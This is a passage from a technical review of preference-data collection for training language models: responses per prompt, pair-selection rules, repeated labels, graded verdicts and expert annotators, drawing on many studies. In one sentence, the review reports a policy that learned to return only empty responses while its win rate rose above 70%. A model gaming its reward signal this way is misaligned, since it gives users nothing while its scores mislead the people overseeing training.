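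The best number of responses per prompt also depends on the subject matter. With everything else held fixed, eight responses per prompt scored highest on helpfulness according to one judge, but were clearly worse on harmlessness according to both. Jinnai and Honda suspect that a model can learn to be helpful from a small set of very good responses, but needs a wider variety of examples to learn what to avoid. That seems plausible, since a model that has learned to refuse one kind of harmful request may still comply with another.

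Maths could be an extreme case of needing many prompts. All correct solutions to a question usually end in the same answer, so a reward model can learn to recognise that answer without learning to check the reasoning. The fortieth solution then teaches it very little about the next question. Chat prompts, on the other hand, can be quite repetitive. Song and colleagues found that their scores rose in a straight line with

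(share of word pairs that are distinct) × √(number of prompts)

Even if the share stayed the same, each equal gain would take more new prompts than the last. The share also falls as a dataset grows, because new prompts repeat phrases from old ones. Choosing prompts for variety raised this measure by 5%, but the models' scores changed by less than a point and sometimes fell.

The training method may also matter. *HPS* (2025), which proposes a new training objective for preference data, varied the number of responses per prompt from 5 to 100 without reducing the number of prompts. A model, rather than people, presumably ranked lists that long. The trained models' reward scores stayed about the same despite the extra responses. A separate measure of how strongly the model favours good responses improved with longer lists, but much more under the new objective than under DPO.

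No experiment has changed these factors one at a time, so it's hard to say how much each contributes. The range of responses and the better examples in Song and colleagues' longer rankings seem the most likely explanations. If a developer can show annotators only a fixed total number of responses, two to four per prompt seems sensible, and going far beyond eight seems like a mistake unless prompts are very expensive.

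### More comparisons among the same responses

A developer can also collect more comparisons per prompt without generating new responses. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on training a family of open language models, tested this with about 64,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, which has four AI-rated responses to each prompt. The team trained on 64,000, 180,000 and 383,000 pairs from the same responses. The largest set contained nearly all the possible pairs, six for each prompt.

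On average, DPO did no better with 383,000 pairs than with 64,000. Scores on some benchmarks, including the maths test GSM8K, fell slightly as the number of pairs per prompt grew. The team concluded that adding unique prompts is more useful than adding pairs per prompt. In a separate test, prompts that the model hadn't seen during earlier fine-tuning gave slightly better results than reused ones, although the best mix contained both.

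This result is weaker evidence against human rankings than it looks. In the most common version of UltraFeedback, the single pair for each prompt includes the top-rated response of the four. If the team's smallest set did too, it already had most of the benefit of a four-way ranking. AI ratings are also less noisy than human labels, so the extra pairs had fewer errors to average out. A person who ranks the four responses supplies all six pairs at once, so a developer wouldn't need to pay for each pair separately.

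### Comparing responses to different prompts

Annotators normally compare two responses to the same prompt. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, argue that annotators can also compare responses to different prompts. A reward model gives every response a score, so a developer can train it on a comparison between, say, a response about gardening and one about tax.

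Sun and colleagues argue that responses to different prompts usually differ more in quality than responses to the same prompt, which makes the better one easier to spot. Suppose annotators follow the Bradley-Terry formula, and rewards for responses to one prompt follow a normal distribution with a variance of 1. Annotators then pick the better of two random responses to that prompt 67.5% of the time. If the average reward also varies between prompts with a variance of 1, the total variance is 2, and accuracy on two responses to different prompts rises to 72.5%. If the variance between prompts is 3, accuracy is 77.8%. Sun and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of reward distributions, cross-prompt comparisons are on average at least as accurate as same-prompt comparisons.

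More accurate labels aren't necessarily more useful, though. Some of the difference between responses to different prompts comes from the prompts themselves, because some questions are easier to answer well. A label that reflects this teaches the reward model which prompts tend to get good responses, which doesn't help it choose between two responses to the same prompt.

Sun and colleagues found that comparing responses to different prompts gave better results than making the same number of comparisons between responses to the same prompt. They used six models from the Gemma and Llama 3 families and prompts from the HH dataset. They generated 40,000 labels with an existing reward model, with random errors that were more common when the two responses had similar scores. They then trained new reward models on these labels, used each to pick the best of 500 responses, and scored the chosen responses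 with the original reward model.

The gain from cross-prompt comparisons depended on how different the same-prompt responses were. In one test, Sun and colleagues sampled ten responses to each prompt and compared only the two in the middle of the ranking. Same-prompt comparisons then often produced reward models that didn't help, while cross-prompt comparisons still worked well. When they compared the best of the ten with the worst, cross-prompt comparisons had little or no advantage but did no obvious harm. Two randomly sampled responses to a prompt were about as close in reward as the two middle ones, so cross-prompt comparisons may often help in ordinary data collection.

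Human annotators may well not show the same gain. The simulated annotator scores every response on one scale, whereas a person may not know whether a decent poem is better than a decent tax answer. The annotating reward model's scale is also questionable, because reward models usually learn from pairs of responses to the same prompt, and this training doesn't force scores for different prompts to be comparable.

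Cross-prompt comparisons also take more reading. In the earlier 600-minute example, the budget would cover only 150 cross-prompt comparisons instead of 200 same-prompt ones. The gain from more accurate labels would have to make up for the smaller number of comparisons, and for long prompts it probably wouldn't.

Plain DPO can't use these labels properly either, because its prompt-only term cancels out only when both responses answer the same prompt. *Relative Preference Optimization* (2024) still trains a policy on contrasts between different prompts, but gives more weight to pairs whose prompts are similar. A developer could likewise ask people to compare responses to two closely related questions. That would be easier than comparing a poem with tax advice, although the gain in accuracy would presumably be smaller.

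### Test sets for reward models

Developers also spend labels on evaluating reward models, usually by measuring accuracy, which is how often the reward model agrees with annotators on a test set of comparisons. But developers want to know how good a policy becomes when they optimise it against the reward model. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) studied how well accuracy predicts this.

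They made ten reward models from Llama-3-8B by flipping different shares of the training labels. They treated each in turn as the true reward and the other nine as imperfect copies of it, which gave 90 combinations. For each combination, they measured how much true reward a policy lost by being optimised for the copy. They optimised policies with Best-of-N and with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

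With two responses per prompt, the rank correlation between accuracy and the policy's loss was 0.635 for Best-of-N and 0.642 for PPO. Five responses per prompt raised these to 0.656 and 0.671. Both gains are smaller than the spread between repeated samples of the two-response test set, and five responses cost more to label.

Wen and colleagues then held the budget fixed in two ways:

- **Equal numbers of responses.** More responses per prompt were generally better than more prompts, but the advantage shrank as the test set grew.
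- **Equal numbers of comparisons.** The simulated annotator sorted the responses by comparing pairs, with errors drawn from the Bradley-Terry formula. Extra responses still helped to predict the results of Best-of-N, but with a small budget the benefit soon faded. For PPO they gave no clear advantage.

A test set can probably manage with fewer prompts than a training set, because it has to estimate an average rather than teach the model. But the prompts need to be of the right kind. When Wen and colleagues optimised policies with Best-of-N, accuracy on maths prompts correlated at 0.61 with the policy's loss on maths, compared with only 0.24 to 0.34 for accuracy on chat, coding or safety prompts. Adding a fifth response to each chat prompt would do little to fix this, so it makes sense to cover every important type of prompt before buying more responses to any. For PPO, even accuracy on maths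 prompts predicted the loss on maths poorly.

### What is missing from human data

No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have paid real annotators, fixed the budget, and varied the number of prompts against the number of comparisons per prompt. Recent human feedback datasets each use one split and don't test others. *PrivacyAlign* (2026), which collects judgements on whether AI agents reveal private information, shows annotators two responses per prompt and has two to six people judge them. *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026) has 5,386 pairs on 2,243 prompts, or about 2.4 pairs per prompt. An expert wrote the preferred response in 91% of those pairs, so each new prompt was expensive, and it was reasonable to compare the expert's answer with several rejected ones.

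Public votes from Chatbot Arena can't show what a second or third comparison on the same prompt would have added, because users write their own prompts and these rarely repeat. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) found that for pairs of chatbots with at least 200 decisive votes, more than 99.9% of the prompts appeared only once.

The missing experiment wouldn't be very expensive by the standards of AI companies. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which introduced a set of open reward models, estimates that human labels cost $0.10 to $0.70 per pair, and its fewer than 20 annotators labeled 2,000 to 3,000 pairs a week. At those rates, testing three splits with 8,000 comparisons each would cost $2,400 to $16,800 and take 8 to 12 weeks. Some of the Skywork annotators were unpaid authors, so the true price may be higher. People would also have to judge the finished models, and the experimenters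 would need to repeat each split several times to tell a difference of a point or two from noise.

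## Experiments on which pairs to send to annotators

A developer who generates eight responses to a prompt but can pay for only one label has 28 pairs to choose from. Researchers have argued for choosing pairs that are close in quality, moderately different or far apart, and each choice has beaten random selection in at least one experiment. All the main experiments used simulated annotators, so they don't show directly how these rules would work with people.

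Most selection rules need a predicted margin for each pair. A policy trained with DPO provides one, because DPO's reward for a response depends on how much more likely the policy is to write it than the starting model was. The difference between the rewards for the pair's two responses is the implicit margin.

### Close pairs

Yang, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal*, took Llama-3-8B and first gave it ordinary fine-tuning and DPO on 10,000 UltraFeedback examples. They then worked through 20,000 new prompts:

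1. Generate eight responses to each prompt.
2. Compute the implicit margin for all 28 pairs.
3. Send the pair with the smallest margin to the annotator, which was the reward model PairRM.
4. Train the policy on the labelled pairs with DPO.

For comparison, Yang and colleagues tried the pair with the largest margin and a baseline that used the first two responses. On AlpacaEval 2, the smallest margins gave the best policy and the largest margins gave the worst, with the baseline in between. The order held for different numbers of labels, up to 20,000. They show the sizes of the gains only in graphs.

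In a second test, Yang and colleagues took one random pair per prompt and ranked the 20,000 pairs by margin. A policy trained on the 15,000 pairs with the smallest margins got worse when they added the 5,000 with the largest margins. They suspect the policy overfitted to pairs it was already confident about. A policy trained on the 15,000 pairs with the largest margins got much better when they added the rest.

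The advantage also lasted over three rounds of 5,000 labels each. The smallest-margin rule improved the policy in every round, while random selection improved it for a round or two and then made it worse.

Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025), in *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, found a similar advantage in a simulation without a language model. They used noisy comparisons to rank 100 items with known values. Their best method paired items whose outcome looked closest to 50–50, and random pairs needed more than 17,500 comparisons to beat the ranking it produced with fewer than 2,500. Close pairs did better despite the noise, but 2,500 comparisons is about 50 per item, whereas most model responses are compared only once.

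*Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) also favours pairs with small gaps. Its filter beat other filters for training both reward models and DPO policies, and often did nearly as well as the full dataset. But it only works on pairs that already have labels, so it reduces training time but not annotation.

### Moderately different pairs

Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, trained reward models instead of policies, and chose pairs with a D-optimal design. As features, they used the last hidden layer of the current reward model. Their rule looks for the batch whose total information has the largest determinant. Searching every possible batch would take far too long, so they score pairs one at a time, by how fast the determinant for the whole pool changes with the weight on that pair. Up to a constant, the score is

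p(1 − p) × zᵀM⁻¹z

where p is the predicted chance that the first response wins, z is the difference in features and M is the total information in the pool. The best scores go to pairs that differ in unusual ways and whose winner is still in some doubt.

The reward models were small networks on top of frozen features from Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and Llama-3-8B. Larger reward models provided the labels in place of human annotators. In each round, the team drew 500 prompts from the HH dataset with ten responses each, used a selection rule to choose between 125 and 1,000 of 20,000 candidate pairs for labeling, and retrained the reward model. The D-optimal rule and a variant that accounts for earlier labels did better than random selection, closest-to-tie selection, largest-gap selection and three other methods. Reward models trained on the pairs they chose ranked new responses more accurately and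 picked better responses from sets of 500. The D-optimal rules also gave the most stable results across five repetitions of the experiment, but Shen and colleagues again report the gains only in graphs.

Smaller batches worked better for these rules. One possible reason is that the rules score each pair separately, so a large batch can contain many pairs that test the same thing. Retraining took only minutes because the networks were small. Retraining a reward model would take much longer if it meant updating a whole language model.

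When Shen and colleagues allowed comparisons between responses to different prompts, every method improved, and closest-to-tie selection improved most. Two responses to the same prompt that have the same predicted reward are often nearly identical, but responses to different prompts rarely are. This suggests that near ties are poor training data for reward models mainly because the responses are so similar, and less because the winner is uncertain.

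### Pairs with a large gap

Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models*, proposed one of the first rules for DPO, and it favours large gaps:

1. Sample responses to a large batch of prompts and average their negative log probabilities. This estimates the entropy, or how unsure the policy is about what to write. Keep the prompts with the highest entropy.
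2. Generate two responses to each remaining prompt and compute the implicit margin.
3. Label the pairs with the largest margins, then retrain from the starting model on all the labels so far.

One study used policies with about a billion parameters on sentiment and summarization tasks, with GPT-4 as the annotator. Active selection improved the win rate by 1–6% on average. The study used far fewer labels than the other experiments.

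Their argument for large margins is that DPO learns most from the policy's confident mistakes. DPO weights each label by the probability that the policy gave to the opposite verdict. If the policy is 90% sure of a winner, the label gets a weight of 0.9 when the policy is wrong and 0.1 when it is right. For a near tie, the weight is always about 0.5. Confident pairs therefore get more weight on average than near ties only if the policy is wrong on more than half of them. The argument needs some other reason to prefer large margins, perhaps that they tend to occur when the two responses are very different, which also makes the update larger.

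The margin can't select anything in the first batch. The policy and the starting model are still identical, so every implicit margin is zero.

Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, ran a much larger test. For each of about 60,000 UltraFeedback prompts, they collected responses from 30 open models with between 0.5 billion and 671 billion parameters. A reward model with 20 separate output heads scored every response. The average of the heads gave a predicted reward, and their disagreement gave an upper and a lower bound. Two of the rules look for large gaps:

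- DeltaUCB picks the pair with the largest difference between the upper bound of one response and the lower bound of the other.
- DRTS draws a random reward for each response from between its bounds and takes the highest. It then draws again and takes the lowest.

Qwen3-235B was the annotator and rated responses from 1 to 5. Melikidze and colleagues used the labels to train an 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model with DPO, and separately to train a reward model. The table shows the gains over the untrained model in points out of 100. The DPO column averages four benchmarks, and the last column shows results on RewardBench 2, a test of reward models.

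| How the rule picks a pair | Average rating gap | DPO gain | Reward model gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.96 | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| Two responses that could be the best (DTS) | 0.27 | 2.3 | 22.4 |
| The pair with the most uncertain result (InfoMax) | 0.51 | 1.6 | 29.7 |
| Large gap (DRTS) | 2.78 | 12.7 | 31.2 |
| Large gap (DeltaUCB) | 2.59 | 12.0 | 33.9 |
| Best and worst after rating all 30 | 3.32 | 11.1 | 31.8 |
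| Always Qwen3-32B against Qwen3-0.6B, no labels | 1.63 | 13.7 | 10.0 |

With 5,000 to 10,000 labels, the large-gap rules produced better DPO policies than random selection did with 60,000. Melikidze and colleagues report equal or better results with as little as one-sixth of the data. AlpacaEval 2 accounts for much of the difference, but without it DRTS still gained 8.3 points on average, compared with 3.6 for random pairs. Luck is an unlikely explanation, because when they repeated the selection five times, the average DPO gains were 11.4 for DRTS and 10.1 for DeltaUCB.

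The saving in labels is smaller than it looks, though, because the label count leaves out the large amount of preference data already used to train the reward model from which the scoring model started. The last row of the table further weakens the case for the rules. The method there assumes that the 32-billion-parameter model wrote the better response, uses no annotator labels, and gives the best DPO result. If a developer already knows which response is better, asking an annotator adds very little. In these pairs, DPO seems to benefit from the contrast between the two texts, regardless of who or what judges them.

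### Prompts with varied responses

Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, select prompts instead of pairs. They generate five responses to each prompt, score them with a reward model, and use the Bradley-Terry formula to turn each difference in score into a win probability p. The preference variance of the prompt is

the average of (p − ½)² over all pairs of responses

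The variance ranges from 0, when all the responses are equally good, to 0.25, when every pair has a clear winner. If a prompt has four equally good responses and one terrible one, only four of the ten pairs have a clear winner, so the variance is about 0.10. A rule based only on the gap between the best and worst response could rate this prompt as highly as one where all five responses are far apart in quality.

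Guo and colleagues prove that a DPO update on a prompt is no larger than a constant times the cube root of the variance. The limit is loose, since cutting the variance 200-fold lowers it only about sixfold. It implies that low-variance prompts can't produce large updates, but not that high-variance prompts produce useful ones.

In the main experiment, the reward model that measured the variance also acted as the annotator, picking the best and worst of the five responses. Guo and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct on half of the prompts in UltraFeedback or in a set of 33,000 Chatbot Arena conversations. Training on the high-variance half scored an average of 1.6 points higher than training on a random half across 12 comparisons, with gains from 0 to 3.4. On two other datasets, high-variance prompts also gave better results than prompts with the largest gap between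 the best and worst responses, usually by one or two points.

They then trained Llama on UltraFeedback's existing labels, using only the 10% of prompts with the highest variance. This gave a win rate of 37.0% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 36.4% with all the data. They describe the labels as human, although GPT-4 produced UltraFeedback's ratings. More importantly, they don't report a result for a random 10% of prompts. In the experiment by Ji and colleagues, DPO gained almost nothing from the second half of what appears to be the same dataset, so a small random sample might have done nearly as well.

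### Why the experiments disagree

How much these selection rules help depends partly on what the labels are for. In the ActiveUltraFeedback experiment, the large-gap rules helped DPO far more than they helped reward models. On three other sets of prompts, they beat random selection by 4.7 to 6.8 points for DPO, but for reward models the difference ranged from a loss of 1.2 points to a gain of 4.0. In the five repeats on UltraFeedback prompts, the reward models gained 27.7 points with DRTS and 28.2 with DeltaUCB, about the same as the 27.8 for random pairs in the table. The repeats may have used settings tuned for DPO, which could put the rules at a slight disadvantage in this comparison. Still, a reward model has to score all kinds of responses, and pairs of excellent and terrible ones provide little information about those in between.

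The result also depends on the training method. SimPO is a variant of DPO that adjusts for response length and doesn't use the starting model's probabilities. With SimPO, random pairs gained 16.6 points and DRTS gained 18.1, a difference about as large as the 1.5-point variation between repeated SimPO runs. Random pairs with SimPO beat every selection rule with DPO, and switching the training method requires no extra labels. The large-gap rules reached their best SimPO results with fewer labels, though, so they could still be useful on a small budget.

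But Yang and colleagues also used DPO, and in their experiment large gaps did worst. The most likely reason is that their large gaps were smaller than those in Melikidze and colleagues' experiment. All of Yang and colleagues' responses came from a single policy, so even the best and worst of the eight may have been fairly similar in quality. Melikidze and colleagues could pair a response from one of the strongest open models with one from a model a thousandth of the size. When they restricted the pool to the 15 largest models, DRTS did much worse, but with only the five largest and five smallest, it did nearly as well as with all 30.

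The predicted gaps were also more accurate in the ActiveUltraFeedback experiment, where pairs with large predicted gaps did get very different ratings. In the experiment by Yang and colleagues, the policy's implicit rewards matched PairRM's choice of winner for 55% of the smallest-margin pairs and 63% of the largest-margin ones. The pairs with large predicted gaps were therefore mostly ones where DPO had already moved the policy's probabilities a long way, often in the wrong direction. Many of the pairs with small predicted gaps may have had a clear winner that the policy's implicit rewards did not identify, which would make them worth labelling.

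Yang and colleagues suggest that their results differ from those of Muldrew and colleagues because of timing. Muldrew and colleagues started without any preference training and bought very few labels, so large updates may have helped, whereas Yang and colleagues started from a policy that had already been through DPO. This explanation is plausible and fits Zhao and Jun's test on recorded human labels, where choosing the closest pairs started slowly and then nearly caught up. None of these experiments tested it directly by switching from large gaps to small ones partway through.

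Label noise probably matters more with people than any of these results suggest. PairRM can pick a clear winner however close two responses are. But Bradley-Terry annotators pick the worse response 40% of the time when the true margin is 0.4, so close pairs could lose much of their advantage. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they ignored how hard each pair is to judge. Noise affects pairs with large gaps much less, but for the same reason a reward model could label them almost as well as a person.

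It would therefore make sense to have a model label the pairs with an obvious winner and to send people pairs whose responses differ clearly but have no obvious winner. The ADPO method of Ji and colleagues is a rough version of this. When the predicted margin is large, it trains on the policy's predicted preference. Its gains were small, but it relied on the policy's own margins, which can be poor, and a better reward model might improve the results.

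### When random selection does as well

Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, tested a rule like Muldrew's on newer models and found almost no benefit. It chose the prompts with the highest entropy and then the pairs with the largest implicit margins. They trained four models of 1.7 to 7 billion parameters with online DPO, using apparently about 10,000 labels in each run. The same AI both labelled the pairs and judged the trained policy against its starting point. These are the win rates for harmlessness with the two strongest annotators in that test, averaged over three runs:

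| Annotator and judge | Policy | Random pairs | Large-gap rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2 | Llama-3.2-3B | 77.1% | 72.7% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 | Qwen3-1.7B | 60.9% | 61.5% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 | Gemma-2B | 73.6% | 72.7% |
| GPT-5-mini | Llama-3.2-3B | 85.5% | 78.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | Qwen3-1.7B | 85.1% | 66.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | Gemma-2B | 68.5% | 65.1% |

Random selection won five of the six comparisons, once by almost 19 points. With GPT-5-mini, the rule did better on a separate set of knowledge and reasoning benchmarks, by about a point at most. Oh and colleagues also found no consistent gain when they trained Qwen2.5-7B on UltraFeedback prompts with three versions of GPT-5 as annotators.

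They suggest that modern models need little steering and that a policy's own responses are varied enough for random pairs to work well. This could be right, but they tested only one rule, which chose large-gap pairs from a single policy's responses. Yang and colleagues had already found that large-margin pairs do worse than random ones in that situation. The null result is therefore good evidence against Muldrew's rule for modern models, but weak evidence against choosing close or moderately different pairs. It also counts against timing as the full explanation, because these policies had no earlier preference training either.

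The large-gap rule did help when the annotator was poor. With Beaver, an older reward model, as the annotator, Gemma-2B lost an average of 9.6 points on the separate benchmarks under random selection and none under the rule. The three random runs varied widely, so the loss probably came from a run that collapsed. In one example of collapse with this model and annotator, the policy learned to return only empty responses while its win rate rose above 70%. Neither annotator in the table led to such a collapse, so a developer could get the same protection from better labels.

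### The cost of the unused responses

Every selection rule requires generating or scoring text that no annotator will read. Melikidze and colleagues used about 600 hours of computing on a single GPU, a chip for running AI models, to generate 30 responses to each of 60,000 prompts. A developer who wanted 10,000 labels would need about 100 hours, which would cost $300 at an assumed price of $3 an hour. The labels themselves would cost $3,000 at the crowdworker price that Dubois and colleagues paid in 2023. If those 10,000 labels worked as well as 60,000 random ones, the rule would save about $15,000.

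Oh and colleagues found that each cycle of selecting pairs and training on them took 181 seconds with Muldrew's rule, against 9 seconds with random selection. They conclude that a 20-fold increase is hard to justify, which is fair when a reward model supplies the labels almost for free. But at the same assumed price, the extra 172 seconds cost about 14 cents, or half the price of one crowdworker comparison. For a developer who pays people, the main objection is that the rule didn't improve the policy.

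Selection can also make each label more expensive. Muldrew and colleagues estimate entropy by summing the log probabilities of all the words in a response, so their rule tends to favour prompts with long answers. Selecting for large implicit margins probably favours long responses too, because the margins are also sums over words, while selecting for small margins may favour short ones. None of these experiments measured reading time. If the selected pairs take twice as long to read as random ones, the rule has to halve the number of labels needed just to keep total reading time the same.

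## Experiments on how much effort to put into each comparison

After choosing a pair, a developer can pay for one quick judgment of it or for more thorough annotation, which leaves less money for other pairs. Researchers have tested this trade-off under fixed budgets mainly by collecting repeated labels, and mostly on classification tasks.

### Repeated labels against new items

Chen, Yu and Bowman (2021), in *Clean or Annotate*, trained text classifiers on 12,000 human labels, drawn from datasets with several labels per item. To target likely mistakes, one of their plans trained a model on 10,000 items with one label each, then added two more labels to each of the 1,000 items where the model's predictions disagreed most with the label. The table shows average scores over three models. The last row exceeds the 12,000-label budget because each of its labels combines at least three human labels.

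| Plan | Spotting offensive text | Judging whether one sentence follows from another |
|---|---|---|
| 12,000 items, one label each | 81.5 | 58.7 |
| 4,000 items, majority of three labels | 80.4 | 56.9 |
| 10,000 items, with 1,000 relabelled | 81.6 | 59.1 |
| 12,000 items, cleaned labels (over budget) | 82.0 | 59.6 |

Single labels beat majority votes for every model and task. Even tripling the budget to clean every label added less than a point. Relabelling only the examples where the model confidently disagreed with the label helped slightly. This might suit preference data better than relabelling the most uncertain pairs, because pairs with confident disagreement are less likely to be near-ties.

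*Quantity vs Quality* (Bertram, Fürnkranz and Müller, 2022) found that relabelling old examples became more valuable relative to adding new ones as noise grew. The experiments compared poker hands whose outcome depended on hidden cards, and also added controlled noise to images of handwritten digits.

For test sets, the case for single labels is stronger. Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Don’t Label Twice*, prove that with a large enough budget, one label per item gives the best chance of identifying the better of two classifiers. Suppose each label is right with probability q. Label errors shrink the visible gap in accuracy between the classifiers by a factor of 2q − 1. A majority vote of three makes the visible gap larger by a factor of

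1 + 2q(1 − q)

which is never more than 1.5. Spending the same labels on three times as many items cuts the random error by a factor of √3, or 1.73, which is better.

A reward model that picks the winner of each pair is a binary classifier, so this result applies to comparing reward models. If annotators are right 74% of the time, as the AlpacaFarm data suggested, 1,000 pairs with three labels each are about as useful as 1,900 pairs with one label each, but cost as much as 3,000 pairs with one label each. The proof covers only large budgets, though a numerical search through nearly five billion settings found no exception at smaller ones. Collecting several labels per item can still be better if unlabelled items are expensive or if label errors favour the worse classifier.

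*Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) reports a similar result with real human ratings. Rating n documents once gave more stable rankings than rating half as many documents twice.

By contrast, *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found in simulations based on seven real datasets that, on a fixed budget, collecting as many as 100 ratings per item could make a comparison of two models more reproducible. The results probably differ because checking whether a model predicts people's average rating requires an accurate average, while picking the majority's winner takes little information about each item.

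Raters' habits increase the number of raters needed per item. If one person rates harshly, having that person rate more items won't average the harshness away. When *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) accounts for such habits, the best number of raters per item on the DICES dataset rises from 40 to 100 for one measure of error.

Nobody seems to have published an experiment that trains reward models on a fixed number of human preference labels while varying the number of labels per pair. The public dataset MultiPref could be used for one, since it has four labels on each of its 10,461 comparisons. *ResponseRank* (2025), a paper on learning from the strength of preferences, trains on one randomly chosen label from each MultiPref comparison to imitate ordinary data collection. An experimenter could compare this with training on all four labels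 for a quarter of the pairs.

### Several annotators per item in HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3

NVIDIA has released two preference datasets with several annotators per item. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) describes the older one, in which people scored two responses to each prompt from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Three people scored each sample, and two more joined if the helpfulness scores differed by more than 2. Each sample had 3.41 annotators on average, so about a fifth of the samples needed the extra two. Using five annotators throughout would have required almost 50% more annotations.

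The team measured agreement with a weighted Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and penalises large differences most. Agreement on helpfulness started at 0.465 and rose to 0.706 after the team clarified its guidelines, removed unreliable annotators and kept only the three closest annotations per sample. Dropping samples that still showed large disagreements raised it to 0.791.

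To reach this quality, the team and its vendor excluded about half of all annotations. The final dataset has 10,681 pairs. If each pair kept three annotations, all the annotations collected could have covered roughly 64,000 pairs once each.

Wang and colleagues trained Llama 3 70B, a 2024 model, as a reward model on HelpSteer2. It scored 88.8% on RewardBench, compared with 73.9% when trained on the HH dataset, which is about ten times larger, and 66.1% when trained on the original HelpSteer, which had one annotator per response. But HelpSteer2 also had newer responses and different prompts, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of extra annotators.

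For the newer dataset, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) collected three to five labels on each of 40,476 pairs. Annotators chose one of six grades, ranging from "much better" for one response to "much better" for the other, and wrote a reason of 10 to 50 words. The team again kept the three labels closest to each other and excluded pairs where even those three differed by more than 2 points. Kappa was 0.890.

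The filter itself produces some of that agreement. When five people choose between two responses, at least three must choose the same one, even if all five choose at random. The six grades let those three differ in how strongly they prefer it, but by no more than 2 points, so a pair with five valid labels could never fail the test for disagreement.

Agreement is lower when measured from individual scores. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) reports a kappa of 0.389 for preferences calculated from HelpSteer2's individual annotators, and 0.268 for MultiPref. In 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, annotators favoured different responses and at least one annotator had more than a slight preference.

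### Grades and separate scores

A grade adds information for very little extra effort, since the annotator has already read both responses. Suppose an annotator's impression of the margin equals the true margin plus a random error that follows a logistic distribution. If the annotator reports only the winner, this is the Bradley-Terry model. If the annotator instead reports one of six grades, defined so that all six are equally likely for a tied pair, the label carries about 30% more information about the margin than the winner alone when the pair is tied, and about 2.5 times as much when 88% of people prefer the same response. A second annotator would double the information but nearly double the cost.

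This calculation assumes that everyone uses the grades in the same way, but HelpSteer3 suggests that they don't. Annotators from the vendor Scale AI mostly rated one response "better", the middle grade. Ratings for the multilingual prompts, which a different vendor handled, clustered around a tie. Wang and colleagues think the vendors' training or easier prompts could explain this. If a developer treats grades as exact margins, the reward model could learn differences in how vendors grade.

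The grade a person gives a preference is some indication of how reliable it is. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had ten people judge the same pairs again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They favoured the same response 73.9% of the time if they had first called it much better, but only 58.6% if they had called it slightly better. The study then left the slight preferences out of its tests. In training, giving such labels less weight would make more sense than discarding them, because a reward model also has to learn which pairs are close.

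Separate scores add the most information when the qualities vary independently. In HelpSteer2, correctness correlated at 0.94 with helpfulness, so scoring both added little to scoring one. Verbosity correlated at only 0.06 with helpfulness, so its score could help a reward model separate length from quality, which is hard with plain verdicts if the better response tends to be longer. However, annotators agreed much less about complexity and coherence than about helpfulness, with a kappa of about 0.43 for each even after filtering.

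Developers can also reuse separate scores. *Steerable Pluralism* (2025) uses HelpSteer2's scores to define several preference targets, so the same labels can represent users who want different things. Developers would have to collect plain verdicts again for each target.

*HelpSteer* (2023), which introduced the original dataset, also argues that scoring responses scales better than comparing them, because the work grows linearly with the number of responses, while the number of possible pairs grows quadratically. This overstates how much work scoring saves, because an annotator can rank four responses without judging all six pairs separately. None of these projects reports how much longer five scores take than one verdict.

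### Written reasons and corrections

*PrivacyAlign* collects written reasons as well as verdicts to train AI agents to handle private information. Annotators choose between two responses, mark whether each one leaks something sensitive or omits something necessary, describe any problem and explain their choice. An AI judge can then use these notes to score new responses to the same prompt. Alternatively, a reward model can be trained on the notes so that it can score responses without them. In both cases, a new response's reward is its average margin over the other new responses.

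Notes like these probably help most when the reason applies to many possible responses. For example, "It revealed the patient's diagnosis" is useful for judging any response to that prompt, while "the second one sounds nicer" adds little to the verdict.

The proportion of time added depends on how long the comparison already takes. At 30 words a minute, typing one of HelpSteer3's reasons takes between 20 and 100 seconds. That adds at most a quarter to a seven-minute comparison, but it could triple the length of a 50-second one. Conditions were favourable in the study by CH-Wang and colleagues, where marking disliked passages in long answers took only 9% more time and led to better models.

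In robotics, more detailed labels were not worth the extra time. In a study with five annotators for *ARM* (2026), people labelled 250 samples per eight-hour shift when they only had to mark whether a robot was making progress, losing progress or doing neither, but only 100 when they had to mark exactly where each subtask began and ended. A detailed label would have to be as useful as 2.5 simple ones to justify the extra time, and the simple labels also gave a smoother measure of progress.

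### Experts in place of crowdworkers

Experts are worth their price where ordinary annotators share the same mistake. Based on the prices in AlpacaFarm and JudgmentBench, one lawyer's comparison costs as much as 13 to 107 crowdworker comparisons. If crowdworkers are right 74% of the time and make independent mistakes, a majority vote of 13 is right 97% of the time, so there would be little reason to hire the lawyer. But if only 40% of them notice that a persuasive answer gets the law wrong, the same vote is right only 23% of the time.

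In MultiPref, two crowdworkers and two experts judged every pair, so the two groups can be compared directly. *Whose Gold?* (2026) reports large disagreements between them on individual pairs, but both groups' labels gave the same ranking of the six models that wrote the responses. A developer who only wants to rank a few models could therefore use crowdworkers. A reward model learns from the individual pairs, though, and the comparison doesn't show whether the experts' labels would train a better one.

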